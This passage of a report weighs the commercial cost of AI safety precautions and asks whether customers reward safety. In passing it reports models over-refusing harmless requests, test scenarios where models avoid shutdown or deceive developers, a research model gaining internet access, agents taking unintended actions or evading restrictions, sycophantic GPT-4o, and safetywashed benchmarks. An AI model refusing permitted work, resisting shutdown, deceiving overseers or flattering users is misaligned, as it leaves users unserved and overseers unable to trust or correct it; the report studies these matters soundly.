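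Few customers need competition mathematics, but a model that has lost half its score on all three tests is presumably worse at other work that needs careful reasoning, such as analysing a contract or finding a bug.

### Smaller losses from better training

Xie and colleagues tested whether mismatched data cause much of the damage. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words and discarded rewrites that were rambling or included comments on the task. They then trained the model on the remaining rewrites, plus the original text of any example whose rewrite had failed.

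They used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, and averaged its scores on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Plain DirectRefusal training cut the average from 57.8% to 18.5%, a loss of about two thirds, while training with the rewritten examples cut it to 48.7%. Safe responses to harmful requests rose from 38% to 99.5% with plain training and to 96% with the rewritten examples. The rewritten examples therefore preserved most of the model's reasoning ability and left it only slightly less safe than plain training did. They also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that much of the usual training does unnecessary damage.

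Another approach changes the training steps instead of the data. Each step of safety training slightly alters the model's weights, and some of those alterations damage older skills. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used a small set of ordinary examples to estimate which alterations would do that, and removed them from each step. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model:

| | Before safety training | Standard safety training | With the method |
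|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Coping with misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 77.6% | 66.9% | 72.4% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5% | 72.1% | 70.6% |
| Safety on harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 44.8% | 95.5% | 97.1% |

The loss in instruction following probably matters most commercially, since almost every customer gives instructions. The method recovered nearly all of that loss, but general knowledge got slightly worse. The method also lengthened a simpler version of the training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

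A firm in a decisive market should gladly pay for an extra hour of training to avoid most of the loss in instruction following.

### When the loss turns into false refusals

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came closer to eliminating the loss in reasoning. They trained a model on safety and reasoning together and corrected each step when the two goals conflicted. Let g_s be the change that would most improve safety and g_r the change that would most improve reasoning. If they point partly in opposite directions, their inner product is negative, and the method replaces g_s with

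$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

For example, suppose reasoning improves when the model moves east, and the best step for safety is three units north and one unit west. The method removes the westward part and keeps the three units north. If the two goals don't conflict, it doesn't change the safety step. It protects reasoning only approximately, because a step that is harmless when small can still do damage when large.

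A model with 7 billion parameters fell from an average of 65.5% to 64.8% on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, while its average safety score rose from 44% to 93%. A 14-billion-parameter model's average on the five tests rose slightly, from 73.4% to 73.8%. The team also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is far closer in size to a commercial model. Its general-knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

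However, safety training made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Its refusal rate on these requests rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests brought the rate down to 22.3%. The reasoning scores above seem to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because that version's safety scores match those in the main results.

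Ordinary customers would get far fewer false refusals than this, since the researchers chose requests likely to confuse the model. But standard tests of mathematics and coding don't count false refusals, so a developer could report no safety tax while some customers found the model noticeably less useful.

### Teaching good behaviour from the start

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the text that a model first learns from, whereas safety training is meant to change the model afterwards. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and made about 1% of the training text synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations.

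The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios that the documents hadn't covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. Much of the difference remained after later training, when the rates were 34% and 9% with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

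Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven capability tests by at most four percentage points. The tests cover general skills, so the loss would affect every user slightly. Adding the documents only during the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this without retraining a model from scratch.

The evidence comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a large commercial model acting on its own for hours might behave differently. The precaution makes a model itself less likely to misbehave, whereas refusal training makes it less likely to help people misbehave.

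### Removing dangerous data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove refusals or filters.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that hacking ability rose steadily during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

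Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model was given the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code chosen by the attacker. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

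This comparison covers hacking, so it doesn't show directly whether the cuts hurt ordinary programming. Any such loss was probably small. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on coding jobs done on a computer, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

The model's weaker exploit skills mainly affect people who want to break into software, some of whom do so to make it more secure. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Weaker exploit skills presumably make the model somewhat less useful for that work.

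*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that China had just proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. If the rules take effect, Moonshot might find a model with weaker hacking skills easier to sell abroad.

The same release included safety work that customers should like. On a deliberately difficult test of factual accuracy, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3%. Because the company sold both changes in one product, the product's success or failure won't show what buyers thought of either change.

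The cuts did little harm to the model's ordinary coding ability partly because they removed so little of its hacking ability. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that the released model performed about as well on three simulated networks built for practising attacks as Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability. A more thorough removal might have weakened ordinary coding more, because writing software and breaking it require many of the same skills.

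### Filters and fallback models

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter the model's use and leave its abilities intact. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes such filters for Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. When a filter flags a query on a sensitive topic such as cybersecurity, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the filters to be cautious, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, but they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

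A customer's average loss is the fraction of sessions affected multiplied by the loss in each. If the weaker model is worth 20% less to a customer and the filters trigger in 5% of sessions, the customer loses 1% of the model's value overall. A security company that triggers the filters in half its sessions loses 10%.

The 5% average can therefore hide much larger losses for some customers. After Fable 5 returned from an export ban in July, users complained that it had become less intelligent. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, software developer paddo (2026) recalls that an outside testing company found the weights unchanged. A filter had been passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

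Anthropic measured the effect of safeguards more directly in September, when it launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two models have identical weights, so any difference in their scores comes from the safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This is the best available measurement of how much a precaution weakens a leading model for ordinary customers. Programmers are a large part of Anthropic's business, so the loss could matter commercially.

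Falling back to another model can also weaken safety. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests occurred on the fallback model.

However, the filters allowed Anthropic to sell the model at all. The company says it chose cautious settings in order to release Fable 5 both safely and quickly. The filters lowered coding ability by a few points compared with an unfiltered release, but they probably gained Anthropic more customers than holding the model back for several more months would have. Anthropic can also loosen a filter whenever it becomes more accurate, whereas a skill lost in training is harder to restore.

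### Restricted release

In April 2026, before it released Fable 5, Anthropic took the more expensive precaution of giving Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations that would use it to secure software. There were about 150 of these organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026).

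Those organisations lost nothing. Everyone else had to wait about two months for a model of the same class, until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. They could still use Anthropic's older models, so they lost the improvement over those models during the wait.

Suppose the new model would have made Anthropic's offer 10% more attractive, and Anthropic had half of the $10 billion market with r at 1. Two months without general sales would then cost it about $42 million, though the real figure could be much higher or lower. The two months were only partly a delay, because Anthropic would have needed some of that time for testing anyway and Fable 5 was a newer model than the preview.

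Restricted release and filters work well together. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The customers with the best reason to want a model with hacking skills can therefore use one. Security researchers without approval are worst off, because the filters are likely to catch much of their work.

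Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If improving the filters takes long, the pause could hurt the company far more than losing five points on a coding test would.

### Pauses and delays in training

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company describes the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Axios had reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

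The eleven-day pause was short, and staff could presumably do other useful work during it. The changes that followed may delay development more. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. If a review added a few days to every model, the total delay would soon exceed that of the pause.

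Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks is the longest of these. As an experiment, the company also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

Nobody has test scores for the effects of these precautions. The length of a delay is only an upper limit on the time a firm loses directly.

### Why six weeks may postpone danger by only days

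Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimate is low partly because the delay applies to only one firm, and dangerous capabilities arrive as soon as any firm reaches them.

If Anthropic would have been first by ten days, a six-week delay postpones the danger by ten days, because a rival then gets there first. If Anthropic would have been second, the delay postpones nothing. Suppose that the rivals don't change their pace, that p is the firm's chance of being first without the delay, and that D is the length of the delay. Then

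$$\text{average postponement} \le p\,D$$

For a very short delay, the two sides are almost equal. For a longer one, the left side is smaller, because the firm becomes less likely to be first the longer it waits. If a firm with a one-in-three chance of being first delays for six weeks, it postpones the danger by at most 14 days on average.

The postponement shrinks further if the firm makes up some of the lost time, as Amodei expects Anthropic to do. If the firm has a one-in-three chance of being first, a postponement of 2 to 3 days would correspond to an effective delay of at least 6 to 9 days. The comparison is rough because the forecasters reported a median and the formula gives an average.

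A firm that delays alone therefore gives up a lot for a small public benefit. In Gan's illustrative model, a lone delay of six weeks would reduce the firm's expected payoff by nearly 4%. If every leading developer lost the same six weeks, dangerous capabilities would arrive about six weeks later and no firm would fall behind the others. A lone delay may still be worthwhile if the firm uses the time to make its own model safer, which was Anthropic's stated purpose. The estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't include that benefit.

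### The measurements side by side

| Precaution | Measured drag | Who bears it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude safety training | Average reasoning score falls from 63.4% to 32.5% (Huang and colleagues) | Anyone who relies on the model's reasoning | Good for small open models, weak for commercial ones |
| Refined safety training | From a 9-point loss (Xie and colleagues) to almost none (Sun, Liu and colleagues) | Often people whose harmless requests look dangerous | Fairly good; includes one very large model |
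| Alignment pretraining | At most 4 points on average (Tice and colleagues) | All users, slightly | One controlled study of small models |
| Removing hacking data | Hacking score falls from 90.5% to 81% (Maier) | Attackers and security researchers | Good for hacking, indirect for ordinary coding |
| Filters with a weaker fallback model | 5.1 points on a coding test (paddo) | Programmers, and security workers most of all | Good, because the weights are identical |
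| Restricted release | About two months' wait | Everyone outside about 150 organisations | Clear dates, but no measure of lost sales |
| OpenAI's autumn pause | Up to 11 days | OpenAI, and later its customers | Clear dates, but no measure of lost capability |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks for the firm, a median of 2 to 3 days for the field | Anthropic, and later its customers | Company announcement and a forecasting model |

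## Do customers reward safer AI?

In experiments, people say they would pay for accuracy and privacy. They rate a model lower when it refuses a request, and there is little evidence that they would pay extra to prevent a catastrophe.

### What would count as evidence

In the running example, a unit of safety that customers value makes a firm's product 4% more attractive. To measure this effect for a real precaution, a researcher would offer buyers two models with the same capability and price, tell them that one is safer, and see which they choose or how much more they would pay for the safer one.

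*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, shows how to get people to say honestly what they would pay for an AI assistant. The researchers asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants, then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least what that assistant cost to provide could buy it at cost. Because a bid decides whether someone can buy but not the price, people do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them. If two assistants differed only in safety, the gap between a participant's bids would be very close to what that person would pay for the extra safety.

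Most of the evidence falls well short of this. The table starts with the kinds that come closest:

| Evidence | What people gave up | Equal capability? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-money bids for a guarantee | A few cents | Yes | Artificial product |
| Choices between imaginary plans | Nothing | Yes | People may not pay what they say |
| Users' behaviour after a refusal | Nothing | Nearly | No purchase |
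| Votes between two answers | Nothing | Only after statistical adjustment | No purchase |
| Surveys of business buyers | Nothing | No | Opinions, not choices |
| A supplier's growth | Real budgets | No | Capability, price and safety change together |

### Guarantees about personal data

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the ideal, in which 610 people shopped on a simulated website. Using an AI assistant could raise their earnings from 20 coins to 35 (50 coins were worth a dollar), but it risked a data leak that would cost them 30 coins. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

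Participants then bid real money for a label guaranteeing that the assistant wouldn't leak their data in the next round. The label was worth at most 15 coins, or 30 cents, because that was all anyone gained from using the assistant. The average bid was 17.7 coins among people who had used the assistant and 13.6 among those who hadn't.

Much of this apparently strong demand for data security was probably demand for certainty. A comparison group faced a random surcharge instead of a leak, with the same odds and cost, and bid about as much to avoid it. Some people may also have misunderstood the bidding. Still, bids rose by about three coins among people who learned that their data had leaked, and did not rise among those who learned that they had drawn the surcharge.

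Fear of a leak also kept some people from using the assistant at all. When participants knew the exact odds, about half of each group used it. When they knew only a range for the odds, 56% used it if they faced a surcharge, but only 34% did if their age, gender and income might leak. A developer that can tell customers the exact size of a risk may win users who would otherwise stay away.

A larger study, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Zou works at Profound, a commercial firm. Each person made six choices between two hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price and three features. On average, they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep the company from training models on their chats.

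Taken literally, these effects are large. Promising no human review raised a plan's chance of being chosen by 11.6 percentage points. If two identical plans would each get 50% of buyers, adding this promise to one would raise its share to 61.6%. When decisiveness (r) is 1, that requires a 60% rise in the plan's attraction. By the same calculation, the promise not to train on chats raises attraction by about 13%.

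In practice, customers do much less about privacy than the experiment suggests. In the same survey, more than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their chats. In the experiment, the promises appeared in a short list, where they were hard to miss.

The most valuable promise could also make other safety work harder, because developers can use human reviewers to catch people misusing a model.

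### Accuracy, labels and warnings

Other choice experiments find demand for accuracy and transparency. In *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2025), 957 women at a hospital in China chose between hypothetical health chatbots and preferred one whose answers were always accurate. Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) reports that 833 Japanese adults valued transparency more than performance. In *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026), privacy affected how interested 1,989 Americans were in using chatbots.

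Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered an experiment with about 5,000 Americans that varies provider, performance, access and price. Users could benefit from all of these features themselves. Researchers could also vary the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon in this kind of experiment, but this isn't common.

Certificates might make such precautions easier to sell. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on AI labels, cites research in which labels increased users' trust. One theory is that labels work better for moderately trustworthy systems than for systems people already strongly trust or distrust.

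More trust could bring in more paying customers without raising what each one pays. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people with more trust in AI were more likely to say they would pay for an AI agent, but among those willing to pay, trust didn't predict how much they would pay.

Warnings seem to have less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people on a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. The strongest label, which disclosed both the flattery and its effects, lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's answers by only 0.14 standard deviations, and people still felt just as well understood. A developer that trained its model to flatter less probably wouldn't attract many new customers.

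### When a model refuses

Users easily notice when a model refuses a request. On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons and distinguished ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as saying that the model can't look up the current price of gold.

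| Answer | Win rate | Win rate against a normal answer | Adjusted effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | n/a | n/a |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% | −21 points |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% | −37 points |

Normal answers win only 36% of the time because many votes are ties. The last column adjusts for which models were competing, how long their answers were and how closely those answers matched the request.

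Voters were a little more forgiving of refusals when a request was clearly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on requests that an automatic filter flagged, and 7% on the rest. But 70% of ethical refusals were to requests the filter didn't flag, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games.

Refusals are rare, so their overall effect is much smaller than it appears from the table. If a tie counts as half a win, a normal answer scores 51.5% and an ethical refusal scores 28.5%. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of answers, so they lowered the average model's score by about 0.6 points. With r at 1, a 2.4% fall in attraction would have the same effect. That fall is close to the 3% capability drag in the running example. Paying customers may judge refusals differently from volunteers on a website.

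Better wording might reduce the penalty. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models gave ethical reasons in 70% of their refusals and cited a lack of ability in only 1%, so they mostly refuse in the way that Pasch's voters disliked most. But Pasch's two kinds of refusal answered different requests, so a model that pretended to be unable to help might gain little. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of about 480 people, participants reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to partial help, in which the model gives general information but leaves out the dangerous details.

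A developer that reduces hallucination by having its model say "I don't know" more often can make users less satisfied. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with hallucinated answers than with refusals, and most satisfied with genuine answers. Explaining a refusal helped, especially when refusals were infrequent.

Votes and ratings don't show whether users leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied logs of conversations with 15 models, most from 2023 and 2024. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, partly by chance, so comparing these cases shows how much the refusal itself affects whether the user sends another message.

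Kireyev got precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and data source. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. The largest drop, 17 points, was for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. The drop was 10 points for the version released in January 2024.

Simple comparisons can exaggerate how much refusals drive users away. Users of one model, Koala-13B, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue a conversation after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses. The study also doesn't measure account cancellations, and someone who gives up on one conversation may well come back the next day.

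Refusals can still affect market shares. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to model user demand. Proprietary models give better answers but refuse more often, which lets weaker open models compete for risky requests. A rule that every model must apply the same moderation could shift the market towards proprietary models, because they would no longer lose users by being stricter than their rivals.

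### What business buyers say

Professional users can judge some risks better than the public. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of answers 5,168 times. Accuracy and harmlessness accounted for 48% of the part of the clinicians' preferences that the researchers could explain, and length, clarity and completeness accounted for slightly more. Clinicians seem to reward safer answers, but a developer could win about as much favour by making its answers longer and clearer.

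McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of about 500 organisations, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two thirds called security and risk the main barrier to wider use of AI agents, which can act on their own. Asked about specific risks, 74% considered inaccuracy highly relevant and 72% considered cybersecurity highly relevant.

McKinsey sells advice on AI, and the respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, so both had reasons to take these problems seriously. The questions were also about what stops companies from using AI, not how they choose between suppliers. A company might worry a lot about security and still buy the most capable model if all suppliers seemed equally secure.

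McKinsey also found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were more likely to report large profits from AI, and concluded that such spending "is not a tax on innovation". But organisations that can spend that much are probably larger and use more AI anyway. They are also mostly buyers of AI, so we can learn little from them about what a developer loses by delaying a model.

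Distrust doesn't necessarily stop customers from buying AI. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of 2,700 decision-makers commissioned by SAS, which sells AI software to businesses and so has an interest in the subject. Nearly 90% said that AI agents played some part in their organisation's decisions, but only 66% said they trusted such agents.

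### Did safety win Anthropic its business customers?

Daniela Amodei argued that businesses are risk-averse and therefore want a safer model. Anthropic's growth seems to fit this argument. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 executives at large companies and found that 44% of the companies used Anthropic's models in production, compared with 78% for OpenAI's. Anthropic had gained more since May 2025 than any other leading developer. The survey comes from a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and so has a financial interest in how the two companies compare.

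The executives' answers suggest that capability attracted customers. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where executives consistently cited rapid improvements in the models' capabilities. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its most advanced models at the time. Customers who mainly wanted caution would have had less reason to adopt the newest models so quickly, although newer models can also be safer.

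Zou's consumer survey allows a rough test of whether Claude's reputation for safety attracts users. For coding, Claude is the main assistant of 33% of users and ChatGPT of 39%, or 0.85 Claude users for every ChatGPT user. Across all tasks, the figures are 7% and 58%, or 0.12, so the ratio is about seven times as high in coding as it is overall. A reputation for safety should help Claude in every task, and perhaps most when people ask for personal advice. The difference is much easier to explain if Claude is particularly good at coding.

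The survey also suggests that Anthropic's reputation hasn't reached most consumers. Only 41% of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it put it among the three assistants they trusted most. The equivalent figures were 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. Among Claude's users, 76% put it in their top three. Either using Claude builds trust, or people who trust it are more likely to use it.

Safety may still have won Anthropic some business. A coding model that doesn't invent functions or delete the wrong files is both more capable and more reliable, and a buyer has no reason to separate the two. In the a16z survey, 54% of executives said reasoning models had sped up their adoption of AI, and one of the reasons was greater trust in the models' accuracy. But Anthropic's growth isn't evidence that customers reward delays, or protection against risks that fall on other people.

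### Sales after a safety event

Safety events might offer a better test of whether customers reward safety, because they can change how safe a product looks without changing its capability. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Earlier that year, the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of Claude.

Anthropic's total sales can't show the effect of the October disclosure, because too much else was changing. The company had launched Fable 5.1 the month before, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which brought it a lot of attention. A better test would compare customers who let Claude act on websites with customers who use it only to write text. If the disclosure put buyers off, the first group should have cut its use more than the second. Even then,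 buyers might have been reacting to the company's candour as much as to Claude's behaviour.

The Pentagon dispute is even harder to interpret. The Pentagon was a customer and wanted fewer limits, so a precaution made the product less attractive to it. A defence contractor might drop Claude to stay on good terms with the government, while a consumer might subscribe to show support for Anthropic. Both decisions would affect sales without meaning that the buyer had compared the safety of two products.

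The data-leak experiment gives a cleaner but much smaller example. In its second round, people whose data had leaked, or who had drawn the surcharge, had six times the odds of using AI as everyone else. This may be because only people who had used the assistant in the first round could suffer either loss, and they presumably liked using it already. The result suggests that one bad experience didn't put most of them off.

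### Which kinds of safety pay

Customers clearly value reliability. Patients, clinicians and executives say accuracy matters to them, and clinicians' choices between answers support this. The size of the effect on demand is uncertain, partly because accuracy is also a kind of capability. A developer that reduces errors by making its model right more often should gain customers, but one that does so by making the model decline more questions may lose some, at least among people who never check the answers.

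In experiments, better data security makes AI products more attractive to customers, and it plausibly does so in the real market too. Even if Zou's respondents exaggerated tenfold, a promise of no human review would raise attraction by about 6%, more than the 4% in the running example. Businesses have more reason to care, because a leak could expose their own customers. Some executives in the a16z survey gave data security as a reason for preferring closed models to open ones.

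Protection from misuse mostly puts off users whose requests the model refuses. Even when a request was clearly harmful, people voting on responses usually preferred an answer to a refusal. Companies that offer a chatbot to the public may value this protection, because they risk embarrassment or a lawsuit if the chatbot helps someone do harm. But the refusal studies measured the reactions of the people making the requests, not of the companies paying for the model.

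Opinion polls show support for preventing AI catastrophes, but this support hasn't been shown to affect what people buy. In a poll by JUST Capital, a nonprofit that studies public opinion about business, 72% of Americans who use AI every day said that slowing AI development would increase their trust in AI models, as did 55% of all Americans. These people may want the whole industry to slow down and still buy the newest model, since switching to a more careful company wouldn't protect them from the others. Until an experiment finds otherwise, it seems best to assume that customers won't pay a firm extra for delaying its model when its competitors don't delay theirs.

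## What if customers see only part of a firm's safety work?

Customers can reward only the safety work they know about. If one part of a firm's safety work wins customers and another part doesn't, the firm will tend to move staff and money to the part that does. The firm may then look safer to customers while doing less to prevent harm.

### Where perceived safety and real safety differ

Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files about once in every 100,000 tasks. A customer who tries the agent on 100 tasks has a 99.9% chance of seeing no deletion. Customers would probably pay to have the fault fixed, but they can't tell a developer that has fixed it from one that hasn't.

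Better information wouldn't create much demand for a filter against weapons misuse, because the filter mainly protects people other than the buyer.

Other spending makes a product look safer without protecting anyone. A firm might advertise a high score on a "safety" test that mostly measures how capable a model is.

The table uses the running example, in which two equal firms share a $10 billion market and decisiveness (r) is 1. The spending amounts and the 1% effect are invented, and the filter in this example never blocks a harmless request.

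| Spending | Outlay | Rise in attraction | Business won | Net result for the firm | Who is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a rare fault that buyers can't see | $50 million | 0% | $0 | −$50 million | Customers |
| A filter against weapons misuse | $50 million | 0% | $0 | −$50 million | Other people |
| Advertising the test score | $5 million | 1% | $25 million | +$20 million | Nobody |

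A firm that cared only about market share would pay for the advertising but not for precautions. If its rival then advertised too, the two campaigns would offset each other and, unlike equal precautions by both firms, would make nobody safer.

### Rewarding visible work can reduce hidden work

Even a reward for useful safety work can do harm if it draws effort away from something more important. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to spend more time on the basic skills that are tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

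A simple example, which isn't in their paper, shows how this could happen in an AI company. The company has a safety budget of 100 units, of which it spends v on work that customers see and u on work they don't. Its return is

$$a\ln v + b\ln u$$

The logarithms mean that each kind of work has diminishing returns. The company gets some return from hidden work because it wants to avoid accidents and its staff care about safety. If a and b measure how strongly the company values visible and hidden work, respectively, it does best by spending a fraction a/(a+b) of its budget on visible work.

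If a and b are equal, the company spends 50 on each kind of work. If customers start to care more about safety and a doubles, spending on visible work rises to 67 and spending on hidden work falls to 33. The company would need a budget of 150 to double its spending on visible work and keep spending 50 on hidden work.

A company that could buy as much safety work as it liked at a constant price would expand its budget to 150. A company cuts hidden work only if some resource is scarce. Money may not be scarce for a large AI developer, but experienced safety researchers, computing power and time before a launch often are.

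Holmstrom and Milgrom work out how strongly an employer should reward the visible task. If the employer can measure that task perfectly and the other not at all, the best reward for a unit of visible work is

$$B_v - k\,B_u$$

Here B_v is the value of a unit of visible work, B_u is the value of a unit of hidden work, and k is how much hidden work each extra unit of visible work displaces. Suppose k is 0.5 and hidden work is three times as valuable as visible work. The best reward for visible work is then negative, so the employer should discourage it even though it is useful.

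An employer can at least try to make this adjustment, but customers have no reason to. Each one pays for what they get from the product and doesn't subtract the value of the hidden work the developer gave up.

An AI company's managers can still protect safety work that customers don't see. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. Managers could similarly give the unseen safety work its own staff and computing power, and stop product teams from borrowing them before a launch.

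Visible and hidden work can also help each other, which makes k negative and raises the best reward. For example, a developer might test whether an agent stays out of files it has no permission to open. Customers want this test because it protects their data, and it may also reveal a model that gets around its developer's own restrictions.

The overlap has to be large to prevent the loss of hidden work. Suppose each unit of visible work also does 0.6 units of hidden work. The company then spends its whole budget of 100 on visible work and gets 60 units of hidden work, both before and after customers' interest doubles. If its budget grows to 150, it gets 90. But if the overlap is only 0.3 and the budget stays at 100, hidden work falls from 50 to 33 when interest doubles, because the company cuts its separate spending on hidden work as visible work supplies more of it.

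### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

Buyers who can't inspect a developer's safety work may rely on published safety test scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether these scores measure anything distinct from capability. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability.

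In this table, a higher test score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety:

| Test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
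| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks for getting around its refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is about 82%. Scores on around half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. A developer could therefore raise those scores by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety.

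Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", and say companies do it partly to look responsible when they face pressure from the public or regulators. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one such test, a version of a bias test called BBQ, as a measure of safety. Scores on that version had a 77% correlation with capability.

A test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the reason. But a developer would have made most of that improvement anyway to sell a more capable model, so the score is weak evidence of how much extra the developer did for safety.

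The negative correlations matter more for buyers. Someone who chose a model by its ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores would tend to get one that flattered its users more and knew more about biological weapons. These results come from models from 2024 and earlier. Today's models are trained differently and could show a different pattern.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

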